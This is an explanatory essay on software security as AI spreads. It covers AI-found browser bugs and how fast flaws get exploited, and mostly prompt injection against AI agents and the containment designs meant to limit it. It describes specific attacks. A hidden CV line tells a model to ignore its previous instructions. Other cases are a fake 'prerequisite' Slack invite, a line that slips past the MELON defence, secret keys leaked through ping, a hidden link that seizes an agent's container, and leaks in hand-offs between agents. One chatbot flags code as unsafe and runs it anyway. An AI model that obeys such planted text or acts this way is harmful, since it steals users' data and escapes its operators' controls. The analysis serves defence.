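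His other evidence is that companies did little to protect themselves. He told Communications of the ACM that well-known measures would have prevented most damaging attacks, and that experts had recommended them for decades. If companies still didn't adopt them, he argued, the losses must have been bearable. Companies mostly faced ordinary crime and mistakes, and could often undo the damage by cancelling a payment, replacing a card or restoring a backup.

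This describes everyday crime well, but a company's neglect shows only that the company could bear its own losses. When a hijacked camera floods somebody else's website with traffic, the camera's owner bears none of the loss. Some harms also can't be undone or counted in money. *What Will It Take?* (Schneier, 2023) cites the Chinese theft, made public in 2015, of highly personal records on about 22 million Americans from the US government's personnel office. The records came from security clearances and included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't replace them. Such espionage barely appears in loss statistics, partly because victims may not notice it for months. Intruders using one spying tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90.

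In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

Rare disasters are the hardest to judge from past losses. In 2017 Russian military hackers planted the NotPetya worm in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. A much worse attack could be possible. If a catastrophe had a 2% chance each year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be 0.98^30, or about 55%. Three decades without one are therefore weak evidence that the risk is small. Criminals might have caused such a catastrophe if they had been the first to find the cryptographic weaknesses behind the NSA's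 December 2026 warning.

Odlyzko accepted that a disaster might eventually happen, so his argument is a better reason to spend on recovery than to be complacent. But recovery has become less dependable because some gangs delete backups.

### How many flaws AI found in 2026

Loss figures don't measure how many undiscovered flaws attackers could still use. In 2014 Geer, who had lost his job over a report on Windows, asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing 400 flaws makes an attacker's work much harder if the program has 500, but changes almost nothing if it has 50,000.

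AI models have shown that even carefully tested programs had far more flaws than their developers were finding. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, but 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of those 423, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity. One of the bugs Mozilla published from the wider effort to harden Firefox was 20 years old.

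Mozilla's system tells the model that a piece of code contains a bug and asks it to build a test that triggers the bug. Running the test filters out most of the false alarms that made earlier AI bug reports a nuisance. A bug with a high severity rating may not be enough on its own to get past the browser's sandbox. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with objects that the browser's trusted part relied on, so Mozilla had locked those objects by default. The model tried the same method many times and failed.

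Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw, which could let a hijacked web page read files on the user's computer, had been in Chrome for over 13 years. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* counted 370 fixes in the latest release at the end of July, and Google (2026) listed 327 in Chrome 152 in August. The decline might mean that Chrome is running out of flaws that AI can find, or it might reflect Google's move to more frequent releases, which each cover less time.

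Mozilla says that defects "are finite" and that defenders "can finally find them all" (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). Its own results give reason to doubt this. Mythos found over ten times as many bugs in Firefox 150 as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 148. When a model finds few bugs, it may just not be good enough to find the rest, and the next model could find hundreds more.

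### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations use Mythos Preview on important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

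| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Only 12% of the reported flaws have a known fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be wrong. Anthropic can also miss fixes that maintainers make quietly. But there are too few people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

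Anthropic's totals also have critics. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic withheld details. Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. He also noted that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes in September while its detailed list showed 202. In the download tool curl, five supposed vulnerabilities turned out to be one. These problems considerably reduce the number of dangerous flaws, but halving it would still leave thousands. The browser figures are stronger evidence because they count bugs that the developers fixed.

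### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Attackers are getting faster, though the measurements look contradictory. Mandiant's average time from the release of a fix to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means that the first attack came before the fix on average, but not necessarily in most cases. For example, if attackers exploited one flaw 40 days before its fix and two others 9 and 10 days after theirs, the average would be minus 7 days.

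*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23.4% were attacked on or before the day the flaw became public, down from 28.9% in 2025. The median time from a flaw becoming public to its first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. Under a US directive, federal agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

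So far AI has not produced a matching rise in attacks. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number newly exploited grew by 10%. About 200 were exploited within a month of publication, roughly as many as in the same period of 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that the danger was overhyped. But these figures end in June, and in late May Anthropic had still not released a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so it is too early to be confident in that conclusion.

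### Products that update themselves and products that don't

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, by comparing the old code with the new, and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes that comparison easier. Whether AI bug-finding helps defenders therefore depends largely on how fast fixes reach users.

Chrome is close to the best case for getting fixes to users quickly. Google can evaluate a flaw, fix it, and test and release the repair in one or two days, and Chrome downloads the update automatically. Much of the remaining delay comes from users who don't restart the browser. Google is trying out a schedule of two security releases a week and working on a way to replace most of the running program without a restart. For software like this, AI should favour defenders, because they can use it to search their own code for flaws before release, and each fix soon protects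 nearly everyone.

Home routers are close to the worst case. A July 2026 list from SANS, a security training organisation, includes a 2021 flaw in DD-WRT, a free operating system for routers. The US government had just added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws under attack, so vulnerable routers were still in use five years later. Website software is a problem too. A third of the flaws in Garrity's 2026 count were in content management systems, mostly in WordPress add-ons. Publishing a stream of new flaws in products like these could easily do more harm than good, because attackers read announcements that many owners don't read.

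Open-source components fall between the two. A maintainer may fix a flaw promptly, but every product that contains the component still needs its own update. Chrome includes about 1,700 components from outside its project. Google is automating their updates, but a small camera manufacturer is unlikely to do the same.

Garrity counted 28 flaws in AI products among the 495, including some in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Attackers used two Langflow flaws to break in, steal passwords and keys, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The flaws were in the ordinary code around the model, so AI bug-finders can help repair them. But a Langflow server that nobody updates will stay as exposed as an old router, and it may hold the keys to its owner's other accounts.

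## SQL injection and prompt injection: why the old fix does not transfer

Prompt injection works on the language model itself, unlike the flaws in Langflow's code. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command. SQL injection has a reliable fix, so many web developers expect a similar one for prompt injection.

### How a parameterised query works

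Most websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by typing an e-mail address. The shop's program pastes the address into a command and sends it to the database:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'`

This retrieves every order whose e-mail field matches the text between the quotation marks. Instead of an address, an attacker types `' OR '1'='1`, and the command becomes:

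`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the attacker gets all of them.

With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database works out what this command does before it receives the customer's text, which the program sends separately. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database looks for a customer whose address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. No wording can get around this, because the database has already finished interpreting the command. (A placeholder can only stand for a value. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, for example, the developer has to check their choice against a list.)

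### From 1998 to MOVEit

The hacker magazine Phrack described SQL injection in December 1998. Java programmers could already write parameterised queries, but many websites used PHP, which had no built-in support for them with the popular MySQL database until 2004. Pasting text into a command also took less code. In 2009 American prosecutors charged three men with using SQL injection to break in and steal more than 130 million card numbers, mostly from the payment processor Heartland.

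Newer web frameworks, such as Ruby on Rails and Django, generated most database commands for developers and handled visitors' text safely by default. PHP removed its old MySQL functions in 2015. Developers who had never heard of SQL injection therefore got some protection from it, much as Chrome's sandbox protected people who didn't know it existed.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010. He says a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites".

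Vulnerability rankings give a different impression. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, placed SQL injection second in its 2025 ranking of the most dangerous ones. OWASP ranked injection flaws of all kinds first in 2010 and fifth in 2025. But MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number and severity of newly published flaws, not by the share of websites that are vulnerable, so a flaw in an obscure add-on can count as much as one in a popular product. David C may well be right about the typical well-maintained site, even though careless developers still produce many new cases.

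A rare flaw can also do enormous damage. In May 2023 the Cl0p ransomware gang exploited a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program companies use to exchange large files. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people. Many of the organisations had never bought MOVEit but had a supplier that used it. In March 2024, about 25 years after Phrack's article, American authorities responded to such attacks by urging software makers to use parameterised queries throughout their products. As with DNSSEC and route filtering, the fix works, but some people still haven't adopted it.

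### Hidden text in a job application

David C explains prompt injection with a program for recruiters. The program sends a language model a single prompt containing instructions to score a CV against the job's requirements, followed by the CV itself. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview, and the model may follow it.

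Prompt injection looks like the attack on the shop, but there is no known equivalent of the parameterised query. A database handles commands and values differently. A language model converts everything it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Developers put markers around their own instructions, the user's request and outside documents, and they train models to treat these differently. But the markers are part of the same stream of tokens, so the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

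The tasks people give models make it even harder to separate instructions from data. A database can compare an e-mail address with its records without interpreting it, but a model can't score a CV unless the CV's content affects its answer. Users also sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as an installation guide, so forbidding this entirely would make the agent much less useful.

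Filtering out suspicious phrases doesn't solve prompt injection, because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. Some attacks don't look like commands. For example, researchers successfully attacked an agent with a note claiming that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. An agent would have to know the company's real policies to recognise the note as false.

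David C's argument is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee an agent's resistance while models have no built-in boundary between instructions and information. It is much less informative about how often attacks will succeed, since people lack that boundary too and some of them are very hard to fool.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone with few permissions can trick it into misusing its own. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy, which describes a company that let customers run a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file that customers could not change directly. When a customer told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, it overwrote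 the bills.

Engineers can fix this kind of flaw by making the compiler use the customer's permissions when it saves the customer's output. Some flaws in agents are just as ordinary. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research on Claude for Chrome, an agent that can read its user's Gmail. The agent started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make the agent read the user's mail. Checking for real clicks would stop this attack, however vulnerable the model is to prompt injection.

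David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no such check can establish whether the model is following the wrong party's instructions. He advises assuming that attackers will sometimes succeed and using ordinary code to limit what the agent can then do. He suggests that an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

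### The 2025 study of twelve defences

In August 2025 Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2025), that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks. Two months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published strong evidence for this view in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through.

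Those inventors had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence and keeps revising. Their software proposed several texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best ones to write the next batch. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences:

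| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect attacks | Not given here | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | Not given here | 95% when the attacker knew the design |

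In one successful attack, the text told the agent it had to invite a certain person to the company's Slack workspace before it could continue the user's task. Criminals used the same fake "prerequisite" trick on people who installed malicious OpenClaw skills. The MELON defence flags an action if the agent also takes it when asked only to summarise the outside text, because the text must then have caused the action. The software attacker got around this by adding a line that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was writing a summary.

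People were better attackers than software. On a selected set of tests, the human competitors together broke every one, while automated search broke 69%.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. Their results suggest that making attacks impossible will be hard, but they don't show that attacks would be profitable. They are also weak evidence about newer models.

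### The case that attacks have become rare enough

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tested. If attackers almost never succeed, the lack of a strict boundary may matter little in practice, just as it matters little that someone could guess a long password.

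The figures come from system cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models, and from benchmarks by the security company Gray Swan. Results for earlier models appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in two articles by VentureBeat, and in a summary by Digital Applied (2026). All of the models in this table are Anthropic's:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
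|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark with "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards |
| Fable 5 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
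| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 | 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

The Fable 5 figure seems to be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, because Digital Applied compares it with the 2.09% that VentureBeat reports for single attempts on Opus 4.8.

Progress continued after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes. The next month, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku improvement matters because companies tend to use cheap models for repetitive work, such as sorting e-mail, in which an agent reads many messages from strangers.

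These results do not show that the problem is solved. Anthropic chose most of the tests, and other companies' models may be weaker. On the benchmark for Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%. Results also depend heavily on the task. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding environment, but when the model operated a screen, one usually succeeded within 200 attempts.

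Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a real success rate of up to about 2%. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all browser scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). Attackers also won't choose their scenarios at random.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

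Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 99%, so the attempts were not independent. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest, the success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. This doesn't prove that any scenario is completely safe, because attacks might still succeed after thousands of attempts.

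Sending the same text again usually achieves little, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts can have a better chance than the first. Defenders can learn from those failures too, and David C recommends recording failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack.

Injected text that works on one customer's agent may also work on thousands of others that use the same model and similar tools. Geer and colleagues saw the same problem in Windows, and an average success rate doesn't reveal it.

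An attacker can profit from a low success rate when attempts are cheap, as with the shop agent that issues $200 refunds. If each independent attempt has a 0.41% chance of success and each message costs 1 cent, a success would cost the attacker about $2.44 on average, unless somebody blocks the attacker after the first few failures.

### Training on more attacks, or on more kinds

Developers make models more resistant to prompt injection partly by attacking them and training them on the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in November that a larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily help. The researchers used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar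 types of attack.

Against the most effective of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks and the other copy on 27.5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that these figures represent 19 and 11 tasks out of only 40. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected model. Both copies were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than leaving it alone.

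The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks, and the collections were almost the same size. The remaining result is striking, but the experiment is too small to show how often a larger collection gives a weaker defence.

Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat the trick in different words. RL-Hammer's training rewarded variety, but the tool earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such copies may learn to resist one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

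He and colleagues built a system that groups attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. They then trained agents to check two things before acting: whether the latest document contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. They tested the results with software that could make about 250 attempts per task:

| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
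|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

Training can also make an agent so overcautious that it fails to complete legitimate tasks. One older method cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to 15%. With the new method, the models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before training.

These are large improvements, but the attackers were fairly weak. They used a small model to write their attacks and had no instructions designed to defeat this defence. In the same tests, attackers succeeded 12.5% of the time against Meta SecAlign on the Llama model, but Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against it in their own study. The tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a stronger attacker might also do much better against the new defence.

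### Criminal use in 2026

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to plant malicious instructions in material that agents read. Public evidence of what they have stolen this way is much scarcer. Most of the injections Google found on the web were experiments or pranks, and most of those Microsoft found in e-mail were marketing.

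One of the clearest incidents involved Cline, a coding agent. In February 2026 somebody published a tampered version that installed OpenClaw on developers' computers without asking. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. Cline had been using an AI agent to sort bug reports, and a security researcher had shown the week before that instructions in a report's title could hijack that agent and lead to the theft of Cline's publishing keys. The attacker appears to have used this method. The direct damage was small because OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have used the same access to install a program that stole passwords.

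Criminals may have easier options, since a fake invoice or a malicious skill can work without fooling a model. Some thefts may also go unnoticed because the agent's actions look like ones the user requested.

The history of SQL injection is another reason not to be much reassured by the small number of known crimes. By David C's dates, SQL injection peaked about 12 years after it was first described, when databases had become a core part of many websites. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, and companies are still connecting agents to their e-mail, files and payments.

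## Agents built so that a deceived model can do little harm

Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will resist prompt injection, but developers can limit what a deceived model can do. Such limits are the closest thing agents have to the protocol redesigns that secured parts of the internet. Researchers have built several systems with these limits that work well on narrow tasks, but the limits make agents less useful, and the leading products have only partly adopted them.

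Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because people trust agents with more. In May 2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but a year later it routinely gave Claude that much access.

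### Permissions outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and others, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted part of the agent. Operating systems already treat programs this way, controlling which files each one may open because any program might be faulty or malicious. The paper applies several long-established principles to agents.

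Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Android, for example, keeps each app out of other apps' private files.

A reference monitor is software that permits or refuses each request according to a set of rules. When a word processor tries to open a document, the operating system acts as the reference monitor by checking whether the current user may read it.

Complete mediation means that every request must pass this check. Denying an app access to a phone's camera does little if the app can get the pictures another way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had such a gap. It asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged.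 Looking up that address would then send the keys to the attacker.

Information-flow control limits what a program can do with data it already has. The system labels data with its source and attaches the same label to anything computed from that data. A rule could then let a weather app use a phone's location but stop it from sending the location to an advertiser.

The paper examines eleven attacks on real agents and classifies them all as failures to control the flow of information, often combined with excessive permissions. The researchers worked out afterwards what would have stopped each attack, but building a useful agent that stops such attacks is harder.

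### An e-mail task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is one of the best-known attempts to limit the harm a deceived model can do. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example like this one. A user tells an agent to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him the price list. The e-mail may come from a stranger and contain hidden instructions.

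CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is conventional software that runs a program step by step:

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the e-mail. It writes a short program: fetch the latest e-mail, find Bob's address in it, and send the price list to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and labels it untrusted.
3. The reading model looks for Bob's address in the e-mail. It can't use any tools, and the interpreter accepts its answer only if it has the form of an e-mail address.
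4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the e-mail.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks the user's rules. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, it sends the price list. Otherwise it asks the user.

The interpreter is the reference monitor, and its labels provide information-flow control. The planning model never receives the address and instead uses a name that stands for it, much as a parameterised query uses a placeholder for a customer's text.

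| What the e-mail contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to send the customer database to a stranger | Nothing, because the program has no step for this |
| An attacker's address, presented as Bob's | The interpreter doesn't recognise the address and asks the user |
| Bob's real address, which is new to the user | The interpreter asks the user here too |
| False prices, in a message the user wanted summarised | The user may get a false summary |

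CaMeL blocks the theft of the customer database even if the reading model is completely fooled. It is less reliable against the false address, because a hurried user might approve it. It cannot verify the prices in a message.

This design also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. If the user says, "Do whatever Bob asks in his latest e-mail," the planning model can't write a program for Bob's request because it hasn't read the e-mail. It could write a program that handles a few possible requests, such as sending a price list or booking a meeting, and the interpreter would carry out whichever one Bob made. But the agent can't help if Bob asks for something else. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, was nervous about leaving this to users.

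### Test results for CaMeL and later systems

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

Progent, another system, uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool uses, then enforces that list (*Evolution Under Fire* (2026)). *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. When attackers were present, the agent completed 61.3% of its tasks with Progent and 54.0% without it.

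Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on newer models. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent handed parts of each task to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
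| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an attacker's hidden instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated this text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the request as trusted instructions and added a step to e-mail the attacker.

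A company that connects several protected agents can't assume that the combination is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and no attack in their tests then succeeded.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, a larger drop than in the original tests. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. The smaller drop for the strongest models suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. However, *Environment Steering* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which defences of this kind either left substantial weaknesses or made agents less useful on complex, changing tasks.

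### Six designs for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to make an agent more resistant to these attacks. All six are meant to stop untrusted text from triggering a harmful action once the agent has read it.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
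| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the text of an e-mail the user asked for |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a malicious file counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model acts without seeing outside text, and another reads the text without being able to act | Corrupt what the reading model writes |
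| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the outside data, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The agent removes the user's request from the model's input before it writes the answer | Influence the first action, such as a database search |

These designs suit agents with one well-defined job. In a recruitment program, for example, a separate model could read each CV and return only a score. A hidden instruction might improve the applicant's own score, but it couldn't affect other applicants or make the program send e-mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, and they advise developers to build agents that can do less.

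### Sixteen attacks on four open-source agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that each of its four agents had only some of nine standard protections. The researchers also tested the agents with 16 attacks, either by sending an agent messages or by getting it to use a malicious skill. They assumed that an attacker could manipulate the model and tested whether the software around it would limit the damage.

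| Agent | Approach | Attacks that worked | Attacks that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 16 |
| Nanobot | Small, simple program | 7 | 15 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 12 |

An attack counted as a success if it worked once in three tries, and as not applicable if the agent lacked the feature it targeted. The totals don't show which agent is most dangerous, because some attacks do much more harm than others.

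NemoClaw's sandbox stopped attackers from stealing stored passwords and changing the agent's configuration. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but it stopped every attack in the sandboxing category once the researchers turned it on. All four agents let an attacker read another user's data and send messages to strangers. They also put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input, whereas an operating system keeps each program's memory separate.

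*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), another comparison with operating systems, found that most existing defences isolate agents or check their add-ons. Fewer restrict which tools an agent may call or train models to separate instructions from data.

### IBM's tests of two commercial agents

Commercial products have not always been better. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2025, IBM researchers with access to test versions of two proprietary agent products gained control of the environments in which both ran.

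One was an assistant that repairs bugs in projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A stranger could file a bug report with instructions hidden in a link that had no visible text. The project's owner saw a normal report and tagged it for the assistant, which read and followed the hidden instructions. The assistant's developers had considered the tag consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent".

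The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used them to take control of the container, the partly isolated environment where the assistant ran. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from one of its own trusted services.

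The other product let customers build chatbots and give them tools written in Python. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control, it flagged the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The container could connect freely to the internet, and it kept data from earlier sessions that another customer might have been able to read.

Eykholt and colleagues judged later progress by examining OpenClaw as of February 2026, without retesting either product. OpenClaw could run tools in containers, limit who could contact the agent, and scan skills for malware. But its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default with the user's full permissions, so an injected instruction could in theory turn off the other protections. This is weak evidence about commercial agents in general, though IBM's researchers point out that companies often copy or adapt open-source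 projects like OpenClaw.

### Why nobody can write an agent's permissions in advance

An Android developer knows what an app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's task comes from its user, in ordinary language, and can change at any time.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. A user asks a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read the issue but no longer needs to write comments.

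One way to handle the new request is to erase the agent's working memory and start again with new permissions. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If it keeps its memory, text from the web page could influence the new permissions. The issue might also refer to another issue that the agent has to read to write a good summary, and nobody could have known that when the task began.

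Letting a model write the permissions, as Progent does, avoids some of this work, but the model can misunderstand the request. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" also needs a definition of "sensitive", which depends on the situation.

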